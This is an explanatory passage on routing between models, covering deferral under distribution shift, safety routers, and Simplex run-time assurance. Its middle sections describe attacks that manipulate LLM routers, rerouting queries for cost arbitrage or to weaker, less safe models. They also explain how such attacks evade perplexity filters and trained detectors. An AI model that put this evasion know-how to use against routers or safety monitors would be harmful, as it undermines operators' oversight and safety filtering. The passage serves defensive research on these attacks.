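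Suppose the lender's rule list decides 8,000 of 10,000 applications and gets 2% of them wrong. Then a new kind of instalment loan becomes popular, and three in ten applicants have one that doesn't show on their credit records. Their records look ordinary, so the rule list still decides 80% of their applications, but it gets 15% of those wrong.

| Applicants | Applications | Decided by the rules | Wrong |
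|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new loans | 7,000 | 5,600 | 112 |
| With the new loans | 3,000 | 2,400 | 360 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 472 |

The error rate among kept cases nearly triples, to 5.9%, while the deferral rate stays at 20%. The lender set line 2's limit on credit use because it worked for past applicants, and that line does not check whether a new applicant resembles them.

An influx of freelancers would instead raise the deferral rate. If they made up 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants and the rules deferred 60% of them, the network would get 3,200 applications rather than 2,000. More than half of those would come from freelancers, a group the lender may never have tested the network on.

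*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes an extreme case, a router that chose between smaller and larger language models. It picked the right size for 78.7% of questions like those it was trained on, but only 39.2% of questions from MedQA, a medical exam. The router had learned to send almost every question to the smallest model, because that was the right choice for 79.3% of its training questions. A router trained on randomly shuffled labels scored the same 79.3%. So accuracy fell on MedQA mostly because the share of questions that needed a larger model roughly tripled, while the router still sent almost everything to the smallest one.

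### Safety routers on unfamiliar requests

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied routers that read a request and pick the language model least likely to respond harmfully. Its main data were the stored responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. A response counted as harmful if either of two automated judges labeled it harmful.

For each model $i$, they trained a logistic regression to estimate from the words of a request $x$ the probability $p_i(x)$ of a harmful response. The router picks the model with the lowest score

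$$s_i(x) = \lambda\,p_i(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar p_i,$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the model's average predicted harm over all requests. At $\lambda = 1$ the router relies entirely on the individual request. At $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the request and always picks the same model. Training data determine $\lambda$.

When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the predictions ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 86% of the time. When they held out whole categories for testing, this fell to 65% (guessing would give 50%), because the router had been relying largely on recognising the category.

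A safety router is only worth having if it does better than sending every request to one model, and whether it does depends on how the researcher picks that model. A fair baseline is the model that did the least harm on the training requests, since an operator could have chosen it. A hindsight baseline is the model that did the least harm on the test requests, which nobody can know in advance. The table shows the percentage of test requests that got a harmful response, with whole categories held out. For the smaller pools, the figures are averages over 200 random selections of models.

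| Models to choose from | Hindsight baseline | Fair baseline | Router | Advantage of hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| 44 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 11.3 |

The router looks 3.6 to 8.2 percentage points worse than the hindsight baseline, but it is on average 0.7 to 3.1 points better than the fair baseline.

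The zero in the last row shows how generous the hindsight baseline can be. Even the safest model responded harmfully to 3.3% of the 393 requests, but the test had five rounds with different requests, and the baseline could use a different model in each. Luck also contributes, as it does when a designer tests many routers and keeps the one with the best record.

Bhatti and Vaddina divide the expected advantage of hindsight into two parts. One is this kind of luck. The other is the regret from the fair choice, meaning how much worse the model chosen on training data really is on the new requests. With $k$ models, $n$ test requests and $m$ training requests,

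$$\text{luck} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}, \qquad \text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2m}} + 2\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change in any model's harm rate between the training and test distributions. More data shrinks both square roots but not $\Delta$, which is zero only if nothing has shifted.

The measurements fit this. Hindsight added only 0.3 to 3.0 points under random splits, depending on the number of models, but 4.5 to 11.3 points when categories were held out. (The 4.5 comes from a separate run, so it differs slightly from the table.) The router beat even the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points under random splits, so routing did help when the categories were familiar.

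The router hardly routed on unfamiliar categories, so the table mostly compares two ways of choosing a single model. Tuning chose $\lambda = 0$ in every round for pools of three or more models, and in four of five rounds for pairs. In 82% to 91% of the tests on smaller pools, the router sent every request to the one model that the fair baseline chose. With all 44 models, it did so in three of the five rounds, and its lead of 3.1 points came from choosing a different single model in the other two.

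The direction of the effect is partly guaranteed, because a baseline chosen on the test data can't do worse there than one chosen beforehand. Its size is much less certain. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison for pairs of models on six other safety datasets, and choosing the baseline in hindsight gained less than one point on each, even with groups held out. On the main dataset, much of the difference between random and held-out splits came from copyright requests. Without them, the difference fell from 4.1 points to 1.1 for pairs of models. With all 44 models, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when either judge could count a response as harmful, but 1.2 when the GPT judge decided alone.

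Even so, a fair baseline requires no extra computation. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that evaluators declare which groups they will hold out, fix the baseline on training data, report the hindsight figure separately and publish the results for every request. The lender could hold out a whole town or year, then compare its hybrid with the rule list alone and the network alone. It could also compare the hybrid with a router that defers the same share of applicants at random, to test whether the hybrid's choice of which applicants to defer improves the results.

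### How much routers gain in accuracy

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared routers with a single model chosen in hindsight. This seems harmless there, because when Bhatti and Vaddina rechecked the released results, choosing in hindsight gave no advantage with the full set of 20 small models, even when they held out whole datasets.

Among 13 leading models, GPT-5 was the best. The best routers improved on its average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost, but several others failed to match it. The commercial router OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from its own list of models, so the list may explain the gap as much as the routing does. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) supports this explanation. Its simple two-model router avoids three faults common in commercial routers, such as ignoring difficulty, and still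 performs within noise of random routing. The paper concludes that when a commercial router does worse than random, a poor choice of models is the more likely cause.

Better routing algorithms don't seem to help much. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by 0.22 points on average. One of those five looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Combining larger encoders (the networks that turn a question into numbers), thirteen times as much training data and fine-tuning added 1.24 points.

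The best routers in that study were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that answers correctly whenever any model does. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) found that the best real router achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's gain over the best single model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the best of eight small models got 60.7% right, the oracle got 91.3%, and the router beat the best model by 2.3 points.

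However, the oracle's score overstates what a router could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. If eight models guess independently on a question with four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one is right, and no router could predict which. But guessing can't explain the oracle's whole lead, which was also 20 points on GSM8K, where models have to work out a number.

Two findings help explain why routers perform so much worse on new categories. According to Lu and colleagues, routers mainly learn which models are strong overall, not which will succeed on a particular question. Li and colleagues found that the leading methods did about as well as a rule that assigns each dataset to its best model. If most of the benefit comes from recognising the subject, a router has little basis for choosing a model when the subject is new.

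Routing collapse, in which a router stops distinguishing between questions, can also happen without any shift in the kind of input. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) reports that several routers sent nearly every question to GPT-4 once the budget allowed it, while an oracle that preferred the cheapest correct model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20%. The pattern persisted when the training and test questions were identical, so unfamiliar questions can't be the whole cause.

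Moslem and Kelleher summarise an earlier explanation by Lai and Ye, that small prediction errors decide between nearly tied models and increasingly favour the strongest. Newer experiments by Lai and colleagues correct this explanation by showing that random errors alone favoured neither model in a tie. The routers' scores were also generally biased towards the expensive models, and this bias decided the ties. On RouterBench, 94.7% of questions had equally good models at different prices, so the bias could waste money on almost every question.

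*Breaking the Tie* (2026) instead attributes the problem to noise in the training labels, and replaces each question's result with an average over similar questions. This improved accuracy on the paper's benchmarks, but an average over old questions provides little information about a new kind of question.

A router that collapses onto the strongest model wastes money, while one that collapses onto the smallest, as the router tested on MedQA did, produces wrong answers. In a hybrid, no decision would be readable if the router always deferred, and the readable model would be left with cases it can't handle if the router never did.

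### Monitoring, recalibrating and deferring by default

The easiest safeguard is to monitor the deferral rate, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the lender gets 1,000 applications a week and normally defers 20%, chance alone keeps the weekly rate between about 17.5% and 22.5% in 19 weeks out of 20. A jump to 32% because of the freelancers would be obvious. But monitoring the rate would not reveal the hidden loans, or a collapsed router whose rate is always near zero. Changes in two groups can also cancel out, so it helps to track how many applicants each rule covers.

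To find confident mistakes, the lender has to check a random sample of the cases the rules decided. In a sample of 300, it would expect 6 mistakes before the new loans spread and about 18 after. But a borrower may take a year or more to default, so the lender could go on approving bad loans long after the shift began.

Recalibrating on recent cases has the same delay and may not fix the problem. A new threshold helps only if the scores still separate risky cases from safe ones, and in *False Floors* the scores separated them much less well on the unfamiliar categories. The lender could lower line 2's limit on credit use from 20% to 10%, but this would defer many good applicants and still approve people whose debts don't appear in their records.

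A readable model has an advantage here. A loan officer who has heard of the new loans can see that line 2 depends on recorded credit use, and can add a question about other debts before any borrower defaults. The officer couldn't tell from reading a neural network whether the new loans matter, and would have to wait for examples to retrain it.

The lender could also **defer unfamiliar cases by default**, which would catch some problems before anyone has labelled a new case. It could add a line at the top of the list that defers any applicant with a value outside the range in the training data. This is a simple form of novelty rejection, and it keeps the routing readable. It misses applicants whose values are ordinary individually but new in combination, and it misses the hidden loans, because every recorded value there looks normal. A strict check can also defer too many people. If each of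 20 features independently flags 1% of ordinary applicants, the check defers 18% of them.

Deferring helps only if the fallback does better on unfamiliar cases. The lender's network learned from the same past applicants as the rules, so it may be just as wrong about new kinds of applicants and harder to correct. A person who can ask the applicant questions is a better default, as long as there are enough reviewers when the deferral rate jumps. If the fallback has to be a model, the lender should first test it on groups left out of its training.

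## Attacks on the routing boundary

The freelancers and the hidden loans went to the wrong model by accident. An attacker can cause this deliberately by changing a case until the router misdirects it. The aim may be to move cases up to the strong or opaque model, to move them down to the weaker one, or to overload the fallback.

### What attackers gain

Attackers can profit from getting more cases routed to the strong model when that model is expensive. Suppose a chatbot service charges 1 cent per question because a cheap model answers most of them, while the strong model's maker charges 5 cents. A customer who gets every question routed to the strong model gains 4 cents on each. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) call this arbitrage in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. A competitor might do the same just to run up the service's bill. If a share $d$ of the questions would normally go to the strong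 model, an attack can multiply the number sent there by at most $1/d$. This limit is 2 at a deferral rate of 50% and 25 at a rate of 4%, so a router that saves more money by deferring fewer questions is exposed to a larger proportional increase.

For the lender, moving an application down to the rules is worse than moving it up to the network. A fraudster may prefer two short rules to a network that looks at everything in the application, because line 2 approves anyone who meets its conditions. With language models, moving a question down to a weaker model mostly hurts the person who asked it. The attacker is then someone else, such as a person who can alter messages on their way to the service. That person could usually do worse things than change the model. Rerouting can also weaken safety filtering, because the weaker model may answer harmful requests that the stronger one would refuse.

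Flooding works even if the router follows its specification. Suppose the lender's fallback is a team of human reviewers who can handle 250 applications a week, and the rule list normally sends them 200. If an attacker submits 100 fake applications a week that no rule fits, the backlog grows by 50 a week. After ten weeks, 500 applications are waiting, and a genuine freelancer waits an extra two weeks for a decision.

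### Control-plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues borrow a term from computer networks, where the control plane decides where data goes. An LLM control plane decides which language models handle a query. It has integrity if hostile queries cannot subvert those decisions. To make this precise, the operator states a policy, for example that at most a share $\epsilon$ of $q$ queries may go to the strong model:

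$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\mathbb{1}[\text{query } j \text{ goes to the strong model}] \le \epsilon.$$

An attacker succeeds by finding queries that break the policy. But a breach doesn't prove an attack, since a class of physics students asking hard questions could also break the policy.

Most research on attacks against classifiers is about small changes that cause wrong answers. An attack on control-plane integrity can succeed without causing wrong answers, and in arbitrage the attacker wants good ones. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the attack raised the system's score on school mathematics problems from 62–68% to 85–90%, depending on the router, so an operator who monitored only answer quality would have seen an improvement.

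An attacker can also defeat a confidence threshold without changing any of the classifier's answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs that raised a classifier's confidence in its wrong answers and lowered it in its right ones. Under the strongest attack, about 20% of one network's most confident answers were wrong. The attack also worked on ensembles, so averaging several networks doesn't remove the weakness.

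At worst, such an attack puts every mistake among the cases the model keeps. If the model has an overall error rate $e$ and keeps a share $c$ of the cases, its selective risk is then $e/c$, or 100% if $c$ is smaller than $e$. A loan model that is wrong on 10% of applicants and keeps 80% of them could reach a selective risk of 12.5%, with no change in its overall accuracy. The fallback would receive only applicants whom the first model had judged correctly. The attacker has to know the right answer for each case, which Galil and El-Yaniv describe as a weakness for large-scale attacks, but a borrower who never intends to repay knows the right answer for their own application.

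### How often the attacks work

Shafran and colleagues tested the four research routers from RouteLLM, each set to send about half of all questions to the strong model. An attacker who knew the router could send the strong model 73% to 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. Attackers who could practise only on a different router did worse, but often still succeeded. When they tailored the attack to each question, they redirected 11% to 100%, depending on the pair of routers and the type of question.

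Three commercial routers gave very different results in late 2024, on 72 open-ended questions:

- On Unify, the attack moved up 79–91% of the questions meant for the weak model, and the bill rose by a factor of about 1.7.
- On NotDiamond, it moved up only 15–21%. The router already sent 82% of the questions to the strong model, so only about 13 were left to move. With another pair of models, 46% went to the weak one and the attack moved up 13–16% of those, so this router does seem harder to fool.
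- OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the questions to a cheap model. Nine of the 40 versions of the attack moved every question up, at more than eight times the original cost, and the others had no effect. An attacker needs only one version that works.

These products have probably changed since then, so the figures show what can happen to a commercial router, not how safe each one is now.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested attacks on the four research routers in both directions. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics questions normally sent to one model that the attack moved to the other. In the columns marked "scores", the attacker could see the router's score for any question. In those marked "none", the attacker had no access to the router.

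| Router | Up, scores | Up, none | Down, scores | Down, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 38.8 |
| Matrix factorization | 99.2 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 77.4 |
| Similarity-weighted rating | 89.6 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 17.8 |
| Llama model | 85.8 | 41.0 | 10.4 | 29.8 |

Moving questions up was easier than moving them down to the weak model in all but one comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because adding anything to a question tends to make it look more complex. On the other two question sets, some attempts to make the Llama router send questions down to the weak model made it send more of them up instead.

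The "none" columns probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the researchers used the same four routers to prepare that attack. The choice of router matters less than it might seem, because matrix factorization was the hardest to push up on a multiple-choice exam but the easiest to push down on every set of questions. On the mathematics questions, pushing it down cut the system's score from 38% to 15%.

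### Training a router to resist

In learning to defer, an attacker may also care which fallback gets the case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a router chooses between a model and several experts, all of which stay fixed while the router is trained. An untargeted attack sends a case to any option except the best one. A targeted attack sends it to a particular expert, such as the weakest one or the attacker's business partner, who earns a fee for each case. Sending one expert too many cases is a form of flooding.

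Their defence, SARD, trains the router so that small changes to a case barely affect its scores. The router gives each expert $j$ a score and picks the highest. Let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the list of gaps between expert $j$'s score and everyone else's on case $x$. SARD adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for that expert:

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \nu \max_{x' \text{ within } \gamma \text{ of } x} \lVert \Delta_j(x') - \Delta_j(x) \rVert.$$

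The penalty is a weight $\nu$ times the largest change in the gaps that an attacker could cause by altering the case by at most $\gamma$. If small alterations hardly change the gaps, they can change the winner only when two scores were already close.

Montreuil and colleagues compared SARD with an earlier method on CIFAR-100 photographs, using three simulated experts. Expert 3 was good at only a few kinds of picture. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in percent.

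| Training | No attack | Untargeted | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 72.8 | 17.2 | 54.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |
| SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |

SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 points when nobody attacks. It still gets more answers right overall if more than about 15% of the cases are untargeted attacks, or about 10% if the attacks aim at expert 3. Few systems face that many attacks, but an operator may accept lower average accuracy to avoid a collapse. The trade-off was much better in a test of finding objects in pictures, where SARD lowered the standard accuracy score only from 44.4 to 43.9 without an attack and raised it from 9.7 to 39.0 under an untargeted attack. When nobody attacked, SARD predicted house prices as accurately as the earlier method.

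Both attacks are defined using the target router's scores, so they adapt to that router. But the defence is designed only for changes up to $\gamma$, and its theory assumes that the manipulation doesn't change the experts' answers. That assumption may well hold when the expert is a doctor looking at a slightly altered scan, but it may not when the expert is a second neural network.

### Why catching manipulated cases is hard

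An alternative is to leave the first model as it is and have the router defer any input that looks manipulated. Detecting manipulated inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although researchers long assumed that detection was easier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that works against changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier that works against changes up to $\epsilon/2$.

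Suppose a loan router decides an honest applicant's case correctly, and that if the applicant misstates her credit use by up to 4 percentage points, it either still decides correctly or defers. The following procedure then gives the right decision for any misstatement of up to 2 points, without deferring:

1. Run the router on the application. If it gives a decision, use that.
2. If it defers, search all the versions of the application within 2 points for one that it decides, and use that decision.

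The search always succeeds, because the honest version is within 2 points and the router decides it. Any version the search finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 points from the honest one, so the router decides it correctly. Designers of error-correcting codes use the same argument to show that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search can take far too long with a neural network, so the procedure is mainly useful for checking claims. It also works in reverse, turning a classifier that resists changes up to $\epsilon/2$ into an equally slow detector for changes up to $\epsilon$. A router that catches manipulated cases can therefore be expected to handle changes about twice as large as the best robust classifier can, but not ten times as large. The theorem counts deferring an unmanipulated case as an error, so a router can't pass the test by deferring every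 case.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 photographs against changes of a certain size, while the best classifier had only 30% against changes half as large. The main reason was that most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who knew about the detector. Stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors. Detectors with proven guarantees did about as well as the theorem predicts. One had a certified accuracy of 37%, compared with 39% for the best certified classifier against changes half as large.

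The theorem does not directly cover attacks that add text to a question, because it requires a measure of distance that is the same in both directions, and adding words is not the same as removing them. But the lesson about testing applies to any router.

### Filters, limits and audits

**Filters for odd text** flag questions to which a small language model assigns low probability. Against one of the four research routers, such a filter caught 97% of the manipulated questions and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. When Shafran and colleagues made the attack's text more natural, the same filter caught none. The adapted attack was somewhat weaker on several routers, so the filter still helped a little. On mathematics questions, the attack moved up 70% instead of 98% with one router, and 98% instead of 100% with another.

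RerouteGuard, a **trained detector**, does better. It compares each new question with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest manipulation. It takes 0.009 seconds per question, and in the main test it reduced the success of every attack to zero. A majority vote of all four routers stopped almost no attacks, because an attack that works on one router often works on the others.

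Zhang and colleagues also tested RerouteGuard against attackers who adapt. Those who could see the scores of both the router and the detector never succeeded. Those who knew the inner workings of both succeeded 26–32% of the time, compared with 86–99% without the detector. The attackers who saw the scores tried only one fixed balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The main test used the same kinds of attack that the detector was trained on, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out that a detector must also recognise new kinds.

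The paper gives RerouteGuard's false alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are attacks. If the detector catches them all and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, it also blocks about 250 honest questions, so most of the questions it blocks are honest. RerouteGuard also wrongly flagged 4% of genuinely complex questions, which most need the strong model. An operator could send flagged questions to the weak model instead of blocking them, so that users whose questions are wrongly flagged still get an answer, though a worse one.

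With **limits per user**, the operator raises the threshold for anyone whose questions go to the strong model unusually often. Shafran and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. It would stop a single customer from getting the strong model for every question, but an attacker could open many accounts, and the router has little data on a new one. Honest users with hard questions would also reach the limit. A badly set threshold can also look like an attack. In the same study, a threshold chosen on chatbot conversations sent about 98% of ordinary exam questions to the strong model.

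Neither study tested **random audits**, in which people check a random sample of cases regardless of what the router decided. Attackers cannot adapt to the selection, because it does not depend on anything in the case. If the lender audits 2% of the applications its rules decide, and a fraud ring gets 150 applications through those rules, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them is $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95%. A fraudster with only one application has a 98% chance of escaping the audit. The audit helps only if the reviewer can recognise a fraudulent application. To detect attacks that escalate easy questions, the operator could have the cheap model answer a random sample of the escalated questions and check whether unusually many are easy.

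Defences for language-model routers have to use little compute, because a check that uses as much as the strong model would cancel the saving from routing. This rules out having a large language model inspect or reword every question. A lender that uses a hybrid to make its decisions readable can run a check that takes more compute.

### Whether a readable boundary helps the attacker or the defender

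Anyone who can read the lender's rules knows where the boundary is. An applicant with a steady income, a clean record and 24% credit use can see that getting below 20% would mean approval. Keeping the rules secret would give only limited protection, because the attack on OpenRouter succeeded without knowledge of how that router worked, and every applicant who learns the reason for a decision learns part of the rule list.

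The lender can read the boundary too, and work out what it would cost an applicant to cross it. With a credit limit of $10,000, going from 24% to 19% credit use means repaying $500. Line 2 is working as intended if the applicant really owes less afterwards, but not if she has borrowed the $500 from a friend for a week. The lender could switch to her average credit use over the past year, which is much harder to fake. If the router were a neural network, the lender might not even be able to find out which changes would move her across the boundary.

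Knowing the boundary also makes some manipulation easy to spot. Normally, about as many applicants should use between 19% and 20% of their credit as between 20% and 21%. If the counts are 300 and 60, many people are probably adjusting their figures, and the lender can audit more of the cases just below the boundary. An applicant could avoid attention by aiming for 15%, but would have to move more money.

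Shafran and colleagues see no reason to think that rule-based routers would be more robust than the ones they tested, though they didn't test any. They are surely right about rules that use something an attacker can easily change, such as "Send questions of more than 300 words to the strong model", which is readable but very easy to exploit. Readable routing is easier to defend when its features are hard to fake, as a year of payment records is, and a person can check that. Most language-model routers have only the user's text as input. Choosing the model by the customer's subscription would avoid the problem, but then the choice would have nothing to do with how hard the question is.

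## The reverse design, in which the simple component takes the dangerous cases

The lender gives routine cases to its simple model and the rest to its opaque one, but control engineers often do the opposite. In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller runs the machine in ordinary conditions, and a simple, verified one takes over when danger is close. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. The architecture is still in use. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), for example, applies it to autonomous systems with deep-learning components.

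Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast one. A small verified component lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items, and then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if the fast program has errors.

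Such a check is rarely possible for a machine's controller, because no quick test shows whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine. If it might not recover, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system accepts it, even if the complex controller is driving slowly, jerkily or wastefully.

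### The controllers, the recoverable set and the monitor

The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe. It can ignore comfort, speed and fuel, which makes it much easier to verify. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the simple controller in the system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The Boeing 777 has a new and complex normal controller and a more elaborate backup, which uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha requires the normal controller to keep the aircraft in states from which the backup could still stabilise it.

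The recoverable set contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of states that are currently safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) 10 metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't brake in time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that a router can't just check whether the next state is safe, because it may be too late to act once the machine gets there.

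The router in a Simplex system is a monitor that watches the machine and switches controllers. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), which applies the design to neural networks, gives the usual rule. The monitor switches to the simple controller if the complex controller's next action would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the simple controller can't guarantee safety.

### When the car has to brake

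Take a car on a straight road with a stationary obstacle ahead. The simple controller does nothing except brake. Let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $b$ the deceleration under braking and $a$ the strongest acceleration the engine can produce. The monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need 0.4 seconds to take hold. After any check that the car passes, the complex controller can therefore affect its motion for up to $T = 0.5$ seconds before the brakes work. It may keep control only if

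$$d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers in that half second at full acceleration. The last term is the braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. With $v = 20$, $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ (in metres and seconds), the limit is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres.

Suppose the car is 54.5 metres away, so it just passes the monitor's check, and the complex controller then accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check the car is about 52.5 metres away and would need 55.3, so the monitor switches to the simple controller. When the brakes start to work, the car is 44.25 metres away and moving at 21 metres per second. It needs 44.1 metres to stop, so it stops 15 centimetres short of the obstacle.

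The formula doesn't depend on how the complex controller makes its decisions. Each check the car passes guarantees enough room to brake after the next check. If the car passes that check too, the guarantee is renewed. If it fails, the simple controller brakes within the room guaranteed by the earlier check. The car would still stop even if the complex controller were faulty, newly retrained or controlled by an attacker. Unlike the statistical guarantees for learned routers, this guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions.

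The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 2.5 metres per second squared, the same car hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. The designer could always assume a wet road, but that would raise the limit to about 98 metres and make the simple controller interrupt far more often. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, the car is outside the recoverable set before the monitor can react. To prevent this, the monitor would have to treat the van's edge as an obstacle and keep the car below about 11 metres per second (39 km/h) at that distance.

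Sha also requires that faults in the complex controller not corrupt the simple one or the software that links them, and that the simple controller run on time. In the car, a crash in the complex program must not freeze the computer that sends the braking command.

Switching back also needs care. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control once the system is safe and stable. If the car used 54.35 metres as the limit for switching both ways, it could brake briefly, return to the complex controller and brake again. Requiring extra distance before switching back would prevent this. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' commands to avoid sudden changes. A blend needs its own safety proof, because a car braking at half strength takes twice the distance to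 stop.

### When nobody has verified the backup either

Proving that a backup controller is safe can be hard. Mehmood and colleagues write that when a machine's motion and limits follow linear equations, engineers can compute a safe controller and its switching rule directly, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear machines. Their Black-Box Simplex therefore has the monitor check individual plans while the machine is running, and lets both controllers be unverified:

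1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a whole plan that begins with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the cycle repeats.

If the new plan fails the monitor's check, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the old plan, which has already passed. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, as long as it starts with one. A plan can be safe indefinitely if it ends in a state that stays safe, such as a car parked at the roadside or aircraft flying in circles that don't cross.

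Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16 fighter jets, which started evenly spaced around a large circle, facing its centre. The complex controller sent each jet straight across, so they would all have met in the middle. Neural networks produced the backup plans. The networks were compressed versions of a collision-avoidance system for drones, which engineers had mostly analysed with two aircraft. The monitor required the jets to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

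| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks without the monitor | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, the aircraft came well within 500 feet of each other, which aviation counts as a near collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass closer together because it overrode the complex controller only when it had to. Fifteen aircraft settled into a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

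These were simulations in which the monitor predicted the flights with the same model that produced them, so half a foot to spare was enough. With wind and sensor errors, the monitor would have to check every position that each aircraft might reach. The researchers did this for seven simple robots in about 2 milliseconds, but the aircraft are much harder to check. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. In the two seconds between decisions, it could cover the next 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds each for fifteen aircraft simulated in turn. The system stays safe when the check is slow, but the aircraft keep following old plans instead of continuing their mission.

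### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this family of designs run-time assurance. Normally, an aircraft maker has to show that each component is safe before the aircraft flies. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) offers an alternative for components that can't pass that process, such as machine-learning software or parts made for cars. The standard is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The monitor, the switch and the simple controller (the "recovery function") must meet whatever level of assurance the safety assessment demands, but the complex component doesn't have to. The maker can also upgrade the complex component later with fewer changes to the certification.

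The standard separates the limits that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor switches. In the car example, the obstacle is the limit and 54.35 metres is the threshold. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They must also work out where the protection applies:

$$\text{coverage} = \text{states the recovery functions can handle} \,\cap\, \text{states the monitors can judge}.$$

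Suppose a drone's recovery function is to land immediately, and its monitor relies on satellite positioning. Landing works over open fields but not over a lake, and the monitor works only with a satellite signal. The drone's coverage is therefore open fields with a signal, and the standard forbids using the system anywhere else.

ASTM's main example is the ground-collision system on F-16s, in which the unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The standard also lets a person serve as the recovery function. It warns that the architecture won't suit every use, and that designers should not use it to make up for a badly designed complex component. A monitor that constantly intervened might keep the aircraft safe, but it would also keep the aircraft from doing much of its work.

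### NVIDIA's two driving systems

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, described a car with both learned and conventional driving software. The learned software, Alpamayo, turns camera images directly into steering, braking and acceleration. According to the transcript of his keynote, Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, the car uses Alpamayo when a "policy and safety evaluator" gives high confidence that it can drive safely, and the conventional software otherwise.

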